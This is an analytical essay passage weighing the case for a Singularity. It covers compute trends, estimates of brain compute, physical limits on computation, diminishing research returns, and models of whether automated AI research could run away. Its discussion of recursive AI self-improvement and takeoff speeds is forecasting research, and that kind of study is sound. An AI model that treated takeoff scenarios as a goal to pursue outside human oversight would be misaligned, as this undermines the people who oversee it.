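Epoch AI thinks training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP will likely be possible by 2030, limited first by power and then by chip manufacturing. The largest run whose size was known in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Reaching the 2030 figure would require a 400-fold increase in about five years, or three to four times a year. This is slower than the recent fivefold annual growth, but much faster than Moore's law.

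The slowdown in chips will matter more after that. Once spending on AI can grow no faster than the economy, compute will grow only slightly faster than chip performance per dollar. At 1.49 times a year, compute would double about every twenty months instead of every five. Vinge's window ends in 2030, so his forecast gets nearly all the benefit of the spending boom, but someone who expects the Singularity in 2045 cannot count on the boom lasting that long.

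### Has hardware matched the brain?

This computing power matters to ARRIVAL only if it leads to intelligence. Vinge linked the two through Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. In *Mind Children*, Moravec compared the retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion in images, and concluded that it does the equivalent of about a billion calculations a second. He then estimated that the whole brain does about ten thousand times as many, or 10^13 a second.

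Joseph Carlsmith made a more thorough attempt in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. One of his methods starts from the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, matching the brain would take 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second. Carlsmith thought that 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that the task was unlikely to require more than 10^21.

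*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post about the future of AI computing, gives an H100 chip's peak speed as 10^15 FLOP a second. The table compares different estimates of the brain's computing speed with the speeds of one H100 and of Colossus 2, which has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s.

| FLOP a second per brain | One H100 | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (Moravec) | 100 brains | 150 million brains |
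| 10^15 (Carlsmith's "more likely than not") | 1 brain | 1.5 million brains |
| 10^17 (top of the synapse method) | 1/100 of a brain | 15,000 brains |
| 10^21 (Carlsmith's "unlikely" to need more) | a millionth of a brain | 1.5 brains |

Some participants in the 1992 workshop that Vinge described suspected that computers were ten billion times too weak. The fastest machine on the first worldwide ranking, in June 1993, did about 60 billion calculations a second, so they would have needed roughly 6 × 10^20. Colossus 2 already runs at about that speed, although it uses much shorter numbers than scientific computers did in 1993. Companies closed the gap some thirty years sooner than Moore's law alone would have allowed, largely by buying more chips.

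Supercomputers have passed the brain's estimated computing power without becoming intelligent. On Moravec's estimate, this first happened in 2002, when Japan switched on the Earth Simulator, a climate-modelling machine that ran at 36 trillion calculations a second. The first machine to reach 10^15 calculations a second, in 2008, was not intelligent either. This is consistent with Vinge's expectation that the software would take many false starts.

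The match looks better for a single chip, since the H100 reached 10^15 FLOP a second in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. But one H100 could not have trained such a model in a reasonable time. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that OpenAI used about 24,000 older chips and 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP a second does about 10^24 FLOP in its first thirty years, so the training took about as much calculation as twenty brains do in that time. The equivalent is about two thousand brains if each does 10^13 FLOP a second, and a fifth of one brain if it does 10^17.

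The uncertainty makes the comparison nearly useless for dating the Singularity. Going from 10^13 to 10^17 takes about thirteen doublings, or twenty-seven years at the pace of Moore's law. Whenever an impressive system appears, someone can therefore find a respectable estimate of the brain's computing power that hardware has just reached.

The estimates also leave out memory. If each of 10^14 synapses takes one byte to store, the brain's connections fill 100,000 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so by this measure matching a brain takes 1,250 of them.

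The estimate of the brain's computing power still matters for what would happen after human-level AI arrives. An AI data centre with the capacity of 700,000 H100s costs about $35 billion to build. If a brain does 10^15 FLOP a second and the software is as efficient as the brain, the centre could run 700,000 artificial researchers, at $50,000 each. If a brain does 10^21, the centre couldn't run even one. Machines of human ability could exist in both cases, but they would quickly outnumber human researchers only in the first.

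### Would a faster dog play chess?

Vinge's speeded-up dog illustrated that having enough hardware to run a mind is different from having a better mind. Walsh uses the example to argue against the Singularity. Some proponents point out that silicon is much faster than brain tissue and that its advantage keeps growing, but Walsh says that speed alone does not bring intelligence and that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess. He quotes Pinker's remark that processing power is "not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems".

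He is right about any program that stays the same. Running it faster gives it more attempts, which helps only if an attempt has some chance of success. Suppose a program solves a problem once in a thousand tries, and a checker can recognise the solution. Running it a thousand times as fast gives it a 63 per cent chance of success in the time it used to need for one try, and running it five thousand times as fast gives it a 99 per cent chance.

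But AI developers also use more computing power to train larger networks on more examples, as well as to run the same program faster, and training changes the network. Vinge added that if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before running it at high speed, "we might see something different". Walsh partly concedes this when he writes that faster computers have helped AI to learn more quickly and from more data. The dog argument therefore has little bearing on faster learning, though it works against faster thinking.

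Walsh's better argument is that human intelligence depends on years of learning, which he doubts a higher clock speed could replace. But speed can largely replace those years when the material is written. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 250,000 years to read that much. A fast machine has less of an advantage when it learns from the physical world. Mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks, for example, so a machine running breeding experiments would have to wait that long for each litter.

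### What if software improves only with the logarithm of hardware?

Vinge's half-joking law about software gives a middle position, in which better hardware always helps but helps less and less. If S is the maximum possible effectiveness of software and H the effectiveness of the hardware, the law is

S = a·log₂H

Each doubling of hardware, H, adds one step of size a, so hardware that doubles every two years produces steady progress of half a step a year, not a runaway. If hardware grew only linearly, progress would become very slow.

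The law doesn't fix how long a doubling takes, and spending has shortened that time considerably. Training compute has doubled every 5.2 months, which gives 2.3 steps a year instead of half a step. If compute later grows only as fast as chip performance per dollar, progress will fall to about 0.6 steps a year. Under this law, AI could advance very quickly in the 2020s and then slow to a quarter of that speed, even if the methods work as well as before.

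Nobody has measured the maximum effectiveness of software, but researchers have estimated a related limit for language models. In 2022 a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann trained more than 400 models of different sizes and measured each one's error in predicting the next word of a text. They fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, in which the error approaches a floor above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly. If developers divide their compute well between a larger model and more text, the part of the error above the floor is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is the compute.

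Ten times as much compute leaves 70 per cent of the avoidable error. A hundred times as much leaves 49 per cent, a thousand times 35 per cent, and ten thousand times 24 per cent. Vinge's joke law gives equal gains for each tenfold increase, but here the gains shrink from 30 percentage points to 21, then 14 and 11. If the measure is better prediction, the measured law is therefore even less favourable than Vinge's.

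However, a model's usefulness need not track its prediction error. A slightly lower error may let a model finish a long proof that it would otherwise get lost in. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one index of AI capabilities, and the best score has risen roughly linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Compute grew exponentially over the same period, so this looks a lot like Vinge's law, but the same progress could look exponential on another scale. Each extra point on the index multiplies a model's odds of success on a test by a fixed factor, so the index, like an Elo rating, is closer to a logarithm than to a count of useful work.

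The slope also depended on more than growth in training compute. The rate of 14 points a year began with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this training improved by 6 points a year.

Better algorithms have similarly let people do more with the same hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, compares three estimates, which imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight, seven and a half, or six months. Their close agreement is less impressive than it looks, because one estimate is of the compute needed to train a model, another is derived from the price of running one, and the fastest is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

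At the slowest of the three rates, better algorithms add about 1.5 doublings a year to the 2.3 that come from more compute. Progress could therefore continue at about two-fifths of the combined pace even if hardware stopped improving. This assumes researchers could keep finding better algorithms without more compute for their experiments, which is doubtful.

These gains are consistent with Vinge's law, which sets a maximum. They show that the software in use fell well short of that maximum, and perhaps still does. This makes the law hard to test, because any improvement on fixed hardware could be progress towards a maximum that nobody has determined.

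Even if the law is exactly right, it doesn't rule out RUNAWAY. Progress is linear only if hardware keeps doubling at the same rate. Suppose S is 10 steps and hardware doubles every two years, so that S rises by half a step, or 5 per cent, in the first year. If better software speeds up the design and production of hardware in proportion to S, then S keeps growing by 5 per cent a year, which is exponential growth. After fourteen years S has doubled to 20, and hardware doubles every year instead of every two.

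## What do the limits of physics forbid?

Hardware performance cannot keep doubling forever, however good the software that designs it. Physicists have calculated the least energy a computer must turn into heat, the fastest a kilogram of matter can compute, and the shortest time a signal can take to cross a machine. These limits also apply to designs that nobody has thought of yet.

### The cost of erasing a bit

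In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer has to give off heat whenever it erases information. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so the exact present state of a closed system determines its past as well as its future. Erasing a bit seems to violate this, because a 0 and a 1 both end up as 0. The lost information has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The minimum energy for each erased bit is

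E = k·T·ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules per bit, so one joule is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

Applying this to a chip requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, assumes ten. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and returns one, which erases eight bits, and the intermediate steps erase a few more. The same reasoning gives about five erasures for the 4-bit numbers that many AI chips now use. At five erasures per operation, one joule can power at most 7 × 10^19 operations.

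Nvidia states that a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its current Rubin chips does 1.4 × 10^21 of these 4-bit operations a second, or 1.4 × 10^13 per joule. The limit is five million times higher, which leaves about 22 doublings. If efficiency keeps doubling every two years, chips will reach the limit around 2070.

The doublings in energy efficiency will probably have to stop earlier. Present multiplier circuits erase far more than five bits per operation. Carlsmith's figures for Open Philanthropy imply about 700, which would leave only 15 doublings. Transistors that switched at the minimum energy would also make too many random errors. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) think that reliable storage takes ten to a hundred times that minimum, which would rule out another three to seven doublings.

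A computer could also avoid Landauer's limit by not erasing anything. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. If it returns 0, nobody can tell which of three possible inputs it received, so it has lost information. A Toffoli gate takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third starts as 0, it becomes the AND of the first two, which are still there. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that gates of this kind can carry out any computation. In principle, the computer can then run the steps backwards to clear its memory and recover the energy.

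Lloyd notes in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that engineers have built reversible circuits that waste much less energy than ordinary ones. But a reversible computer still has to erase the errors it makes, and Landauer's minimum applies to each bit it erases.

### How much can present chips still gain?

Ho and his co-authors estimated a nearer limit, for silicon chips of the present kind, which erase bits. They added up the two main uses of energy in an operation, switching transistors and charging the wires between them. A 4-bit operation needs somewhere between 30 and 3,000 transistors, and the energy to charge the wires depends on their length and the square of the voltage. Because all these quantities are uncertain, they drew values at random from plausible ranges and calculated the result many times. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, with an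 uncertainty of about a factor of five either way.

Ho's team put its central estimate of the limit at 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, and Forethought was still using a figure of about 200 in 2025. The Rubin site could improve by a factor of 336, or 8.4 doublings, before reaching that limit. This factor is larger, even though Rubin is the later chip, because the site's power also runs its cooling and networks and because Ho's team made its comparison in 16-bit operations. Measured in 16-bit operations, the Rubin site has a factor of about 180 left. If efficiency doubles every two years, chips would reach the central estimate in the early 2040s.

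The table also shows how many operations per second each level of efficiency would allow on 20 watts, the power a human brain uses.

| | 4-bit operations per joule | Doublings left | Operations a second on 20 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin site, 2026 | 1.4 × 10^13 | – | 2.8 × 10^14 |
| Limit for present kind of chip | 4.7 × 10^15 | 8 | 9.4 × 10^16 |
| Landauer's limit, 700 erasures per operation | 5 × 10^17 | 15 | 10^19 |
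| Landauer's limit, 5 erasures per operation | 7 × 10^19 | 22 | 1.4 × 10^21 |

Carlsmith thought 10^15 operations a second was more likely than not enough to match a brain. If a brain does the equivalent of that, it is still three or four times as efficient as the Rubin site, and the best possible chip of the present kind could run 94 brains on the power that one brain uses. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^17, that chip would fall just short of running one brain on the same power.

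Under Landauer's limit, a machine running on 20 watts, as the brain does, can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith thinks the brain's computing power is probably below this figure, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because a brain need not compute by erasing bits.

A machine could match a brain's abilities long before it could run on 20 watts, as a brain does. *Energetics of the brain and AI* quotes an argument that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, around half of what humanity uses, and that matching the brain's efficiency would take forty doublings, or 120 years. But at Rubin's efficiency, 10 terawatts would power 1.4 × 10^26 operations a second, 140,000 times the 10^21 that Carlsmith thought was unlikely to be needed. Even 10^21 would take only 71 megawatts, less than Nvidia's example site uses.

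Efficiency matters more for the price of computing. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and Ho and colleagues calculate that running it for five years takes about $3,000 of electricity. If chips became almost free, electricity would set the minimum price. At Ho and colleagues' efficiency limit, that minimum would be very low, since 10^15 operations a second would take about a fifth of a watt, or 19 cents' worth of electricity a year.

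### How fast can a kilogram compute?

Landauer's limit concerns the energy a computer gives off. Two other bounds depend on the energy it contains, so reversible computing cannot avoid them. In the 1960s the mathematician Hans Bremermann combined E = mc² with quantum theory to derive one of them, a maximum of mc²/h bits a second, where m is the computer's mass and h is Planck's constant. This is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second for each kilogram.

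Lloyd's bound rests on a later theorem. A physical system with average energy E needs at least h/4E to change into a state fully distinguishable from the one before. It can therefore take at most 4E/h steps a second, which is 5.4 × 10^50 for a kilogram, exactly four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the energy among more processors does not raise this total, because each one slows in proportion. Lloyd notes that critics had faulted Bremermann for misreading the uncertainty principle, but the factor of four hardly matters in practice.

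A one-litre computer at Lloyd's limit would have to turn all its mass into energy. Its memory would be at about 600 million degrees, and Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. He estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform at most about 10^40 operations a second.

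A Rubin chip does 3.5 × 10^16 operations a second. Assuming one kilogram of hardware per chip, that speed would have to double about 78 times to reach the limit for ordinary matter, 112 times to reach Bremermann's limit and 114 times to reach Lloyd's. These counts are rough because the hardware may weigh more and a 4-bit operation takes dozens of elementary steps, but correcting for either would change them by only a few doublings.

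The speed of light is a more practical limit. Light travels 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of an H100, so a signal cannot cross a larger machine within a cycle. Adding hardware lets a machine do more things at once, but it also lengthens the delays between its parts.

These delays still allow minds much faster than ours. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time. A machine that worked like a brain but ran a million times faster, like the prisoner in Vinge's thought experiment, would therefore have to be less than 45 centimetres across. It might be very hard to cool, but the speed of light does not rule it out.

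### A high ceiling

Together these bounds rule out infinite computing speed and set an upper limit on growth, but that limit is far above anything a human brain does. Yampolskiy, who lists them among the arguments against endless self-improvement, agrees that we are "obviously far away" from the limit set by the matter available.

AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. Forethought suggests that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Combined with the five-million-fold gain in efficiency that Landauer's limit allows, these increases could multiply total computing power by about 1.5 trillion.

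Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year. If total computing power grew at that rate, it would reach the ceiling in about 17 years. Capturing all the Sun's energy would raise the ceiling another billionfold and allow 13 more years of growth. So physics permits an enormous increase in computing, but without reversible computers, growth at this rate couldn't last even half a century.

None of this shows that anyone can build machines near these limits. Lloyd writes that there is "no guarantee" of reaching them, and Forethought allows that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before machines get there. A technology can level off far below its physical limit, as airliners did when they stopped getting faster at less than a millionth of the speed of light.

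The bounds on hardware also don't show how much a machine could achieve with each operation. Forethought guesses that better software could be worth another factor of a trillion. The guess starts from how much calculation a person's brain does while they grow up, and adds a large allowance for better teaching and better algorithms than evolution found. It is much less certain than Landauer's limit.

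### What chaos puts out of reach

More computing power also helps less with some tasks than with others. In a chaotic system, small errors double at roughly regular intervals until the forecast is useless. The length of a useful forecast is therefore

time = doubling time × log₂(largest acceptable error / initial error)

By this formula, measurements a thousand times better buy only about ten more doubling times.

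*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) uses this to argue that superintelligent machines might be only slightly better than people. Its simplest example is a number that is squared once a second and then reduced by 1.9. If it starts at 0.5, it goes to −1.65, then to 0.82, and keeps jumping without ever repeating. If the number is an object's position in metres, and someone measures the starting point to within a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom, the forecast fails after 49 seconds. If the measurement is a million times more precise, the forecast fails after 74 seconds.

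The weather may be harder to predict than this formula suggests. Small gusts become unpredictable much sooner than whole storms, and errors in forecasting them spread to larger scales. Each improvement in detail therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before, and the total forecast time can stay finite, as in Yudkowsky's halving series. The paper cites research from 2019 that puts the limit for local forecasts at 15 to 16 days, however good the data.

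If that is right, no machine will be able to predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, or work out which small act today would produce a particular result in twenty years if that result depends on a long chain of chaotic events.

But people often don't need such forecasts. The number in the example always stays between −2 and 2, and anyone can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January. A pilot flying through turbulence corrects for each gust as it comes. Chaos can also make control easier, because small pushes have large effects. In the early 1980s NASA engineers used small engine burns and several passes of the Moon to send an old spacecraft to a comet it was never designed to visit.

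The paper reaches its conclusion partly by defining intelligence as the ability to predict and plan. But mathematicians and programmers mostly work on problems that involve no chaos, and engineers build machines to behave predictably. The paper itself points out that even in a chaotic market, a trader who sees five seconds further ahead than everyone else can dominate.

### Waiting for experiments

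A fast mind also has to wait for experimental results. A trial that measures how many patients survive five years after a new treatment takes at least five years. Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, of which people spend 70 thinking and 30 waiting for experiments. Infinitely fast thinkers would still need 30 weeks, so the project would go only about 3.3 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law again, with experiments in place of the steps a program must run in sequence.

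Researchers can shorten the wait by testing a thousand drugs at once, or by choosing better experiments so that they need fewer. They can also replace an experiment with a simulation if they already know the relevant laws and have enough computing power, as chip designers do before they manufacture anything. But a simulation cannot reveal a side effect that depends on biology nobody has discovered.

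Someone also has to do the physical work. *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI systems will at first direct human workers, and could make them about as productive as today's best workers, or more productive. After that, how fast people can work becomes the limit until robots can take over.

AI research is less exposed to these delays than medicine, because most of its experiments run on computers. But an advanced chip still takes about three months to manufacture. If each doubling of efficiency required one such cycle, the 22 doublings up to Landauer's limit would take five and a half years, even if the designers could think infinitely fast. Vinge's hard takeoff lasts only a few hundred hours, so it would have to happen on existing hardware, before the first improved chips left the factory.

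## Do diminishing returns stop the feedback loop?

A takeoff on existing hardware has to come from better software, which AI systems could write without waiting for new chips. But improvements may get harder to find as the easy ideas run out. If each improvement takes more work than the last, AI systems doing the research could need all their extra ability just to keep progress steady.

### The case for diminishing returns

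*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easiest fish are caught first, so each later catch takes longer. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies put far more people and money into it.

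The singularity hypothesis requires growth to speed up for a long time, not just avoid such a decline. Thorstad points out that even exponential growth is often too slow. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Nick Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, passes a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad considers such claims very unlikely from the outset, so their supporters need strong evidence. He finds that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom provides it.

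He also writes that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false. His argument doesn't show this, because a claim that nobody has adequately supported may still be true. How unlikely the hypothesis seems at the outset also depends on what we compare it with. Accelerating growth looks bizarre next to drug research, but less so next to world output, which accelerated for most of the past ten thousand years.

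Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a similar argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make progress, and called this the "complexity brake". Their main example was the brain. They thought that software as intelligent as people would require a scientific understanding of human thought, and that this understanding would not grow exponentially. Kurzweil replied that the brain's design has to fit into the genome, which compresses to about 50 megabytes, so the brain must contain a lot of repetition.

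Developers have since avoided much of this problem by training networks on text instead of working out how people think. The brake may still slow neuroscience, but nobody needed a theory of mathematical insight to build AI systems that have solved almost all the problems in FrontierMath. That leaves only the argument's general claim that research gets harder.

The computer scientist Ed Felten, writing on Princeton's CITP Blog, thinks designing machines may be like playing chess, where more computing power helps less and less. If intelligence rises at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it will grow roughly as T·log T over time T. Between year 10 and year 1,000 it would increase about 300-fold, versus 100-fold for linear growth. Felten finds returns of this kind very plausible but doesn't claim to know. The comparison with chess depends on the scale used to measure skill, since Elo ratings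 are logarithmic.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from Bostrom's formula, in which the growth rate of intelligence equals the effort spent on improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. But if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and growth is linear.

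To find out whether recalcitrance would rise, Benthall looks at prediction, which is part of almost every intellectual task. His model is a machine that gives each hypothesis an initial probability and updates it with data according to Bayes' theorem. It can improve its predictions in four ways:

- It can do the calculation more accurately, but not better than perfectly.
- It can do the calculation faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
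- It can start with better initial probabilities, but without data it has no intelligent way to choose them.
- It can get better data, but only by interacting with the world.

Benthall concludes that a machine can't improve itself much by rewriting its own code, and that anyone worried about AI should focus more on who controls data. He accepts that his argument against an intelligence explosion is not decisive. Its main weakness is that it shows where improvement must stop but not how far machines are from that point. Perfect Bayesian calculation takes so much computation that no machine comes close to it on realistic problems, which leaves plenty of room for better approximations.

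The limit on data is more serious, though it varies between fields. Naam, who had argued from chemistry that designing minds is hard, returned to the subject in a 2026 essay. He expects AI to become superhuman in fields such as formal mathematics and parts of programming, where a machine can generate endless problems and check its own answers. In other fields, he writes, even the best models still need far more training data than people do.

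### The condition for a runaway

These arguments all support the claim that research gets harder, but a more capable AI can also do more research. In Thorstad's pond, each catch might add more anglers even as the fish get harder to catch. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much extra ability a machine gains by using its ability to improve itself.

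Economists describe the two effects with one equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−b)·R^l

Here A is the performance of a technology and R is the research effort. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If b is 0, a fixed number of researchers produce the same percentage gain every year. If b is 1, they add the same amount every year, so the percentage gain falls. The exponent l measures how much extra researchers help. If l is 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done. In practice l is probably lower, because researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work.

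Now suppose that AI does all the research. If a better method halves the computing power that each artificial researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Research effort is then proportional to performance, so A can take the place of R, apart from a constant c:

dA/dt = c·A^(1 + l − b)

This is the growth equation with p = 1 + l − b. Growth is faster than exponential if p is above 1, which happens when l is larger than b. A runaway therefore happens if the returns to research, r = l/b, are above 1.

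Dividing the original equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, A^(−b)·R^l. For this rate to stay constant, A^b has to grow as fast as R^l, so performance doubles l/b times for each doubling of effort. Researchers can therefore estimate r from historical data by counting how many times performance doubled during a period of steady growth and dividing by the number of times effort doubled.

### What Moore's law shows

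Thorstad's figure for chips comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. They found that keeping Moore's law going in 2014 took about 18 times as many researchers as in 1971, or 4.2 doublings of effort. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times, so r was about 5.

The best-known example of diminishing returns therefore easily passes the test for a runaway. Each researcher achieved a much smaller percentage gain in 2014 than in 1971, but over that period chips improved about three-million-fold while research effort grew only 18-fold. If effort had grown as fast as chips improved, progress would have accelerated sharply. With l at 1 and b at 0.2, p is 1.8 and each doubling takes only 57 per cent as long as the one before.

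This doesn't mean Moore's law could have become a runaway feedback loop on its own, because denser chips do not design their successors, and companies still have to build factories and wait months for each new batch.

Chips may also be an unusually favourable case. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and his co-authors estimated that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had slowed. Their figures imply an r of about a third. If the number of researchers grew only as fast as productivity, progress in an economy like that would keep slowing.

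So a runaway is still possible even if ideas get harder to find. Thorstad's examples show that b is above zero, but to rule out a runaway he would have to show that b is at least as large as l.

### Estimates for AI software

For software, performance usually means efficiency, or how little compute a program needs to reach a given result. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* compares three rates of improvement, and at the slowest, efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year. At that rate, r is 1.5 if research effort doubles once a year and 0.75 if it doubles every six months. So r depends on whether people measure research effort by the number of researchers, which has grown fairly slowly, or by the compute for their experiments, which has grown much faster.

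In 2024 Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software. Its central estimates ranged from about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish to about 3.5 for programs that solve SAT problems, with image recognition at about 1.4. Most were too uncertain to settle whether r is above 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. In a later model, Forethought let r range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of about 1.2. The table shows what these values imply if l is 1, AI does all the research, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

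| r | p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.5 | 2.8 times as long | 18,000 years |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.19 times as long | 25 years |
| 1 | 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 0.89 times as long | 6.3 years |
| 3.6 | 1.72 | 0.61 times as long | 2.5 years |

The estimates in that range therefore allow almost anything from stagnation to an explosion. Near the threshold, however, the exact value matters less than one might expect from the word "runaway". With an r of 0.8, efficiency still rises a thousandfold in 25 years without a runaway. With an r of 1.2, the eleventh doubling takes about a third as long as the first, which is fast but much slower than Vinge's few hundred hours.

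r would not stay constant either. It would fall as software approached the best possible efficiency, so the later Forethought model includes a ceiling on efficiency. The model gives about a 60 per cent chance that automated research would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would produce more than ten. These figures assume that research has already been fully automated, and the model's inputs are partly guesses.

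All these estimates of r also come from research that people did. A million copies of one AI system might all have the same blind spots, which would make l lower than it is for a million different people. They could also share each discovery immediately and never retire, which might make l higher.

The condition r > 1 applies only once AI does all the work. Until then, the tasks left to people limit the gain, as Amdahl's law describes. The forum post *the ai explosion might never happen* summarises a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, whose median estimate was that AI would take 2.9 years to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of all cognitive tasks to 100 per cent, with an 80 per cent interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. Even if r is above 1, the effect might not appear in the growth curve for years.

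### Would a shortage of chips stop it?

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If AI systems multiply the number of researchers a thousandfold but not the number of chips, most of those researchers may have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well one input can replace another. When σ is 0, more of one input is useless without more of the other. The higher σ is, the more easily extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

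In the standard formula, if compute and labour have equal weight and compute is fixed, unlimited labour speeds up research by a factor of at most

2^(σ/(1−σ))

when σ is below 1. This is twofold for a σ of 0.5, 16-fold for 0.8 and 512-fold for 0.9. At 1 or above there is no limit.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their estimate was about 2.6 when they counted all research compute in the same way, but close to zero when they assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading models of the time. The first estimate implies that a shortage of chips would not stop the loop, and the second that even unlimited artificial researchers would hardly speed it up. The data cover only four companies and ten years, which makes it difficult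 to choose between the estimates.

Davidson, who works at Forethought, thinks researchers could get around much of the shortage by running smaller experiments, choosing them better and stopping the unpromising ones early. More efficient software would also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same hardware could run more of them. This last reply is weaker if only the largest experiments matter, because developers tend to use the saved compute for larger models.

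The shortage can prevent a runaway even without such a strict limit. If σ is 1 and labour has half the weight, doubling researchers with fixed compute raises research effort by only 41 per cent. That weight halves the exponent on AI labour, so a runaway requires r to exceed 2 instead of 1, unless experiments also come to need less compute. Forethought's median of 1.2 would then be too low. Whether the loop runs away may therefore depend more on how experiments scale than on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

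The time each test takes is a further limit. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that search for improvements by testing one hypothesis at a time. An agent's intelligence is the chance that it picks the best hypothesis instead of choosing at random. If only a tiny fraction of the hypotheses are good, an agent with an intelligence of 0.9 finds a good one about nine times as fast as an agent with 0.1, however hard the problem is. Its largest advantage in the simulations was 8.9-fold. Even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, compared with 9.4 when tests were a hundred times faster, as on a computer.

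Luuk's ceiling follows partly from his definition of intelligence, which caps it at 1. In his model, a more intelligent mind chooses better from a given list of ideas, but it cannot add an idea that nobody else would have thought of or invent a quicker test. He accepts that the limit is weaker for purely digital work, although testing a new way to train the largest AI models can still take months.

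### How much does AI speed up AI research now?

Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from AI companies, and outsiders can't check most of it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on them, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. OpenAI counts 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work.

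If an agent did as much in a day as a researcher, research effort would be about four times as large. But the agents mostly write code and run experiments, and OpenAI's data show that they rarely do high-level planning. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully still needed human intervention. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI says this coincided with more compute as well as greater use of agents, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from AI.

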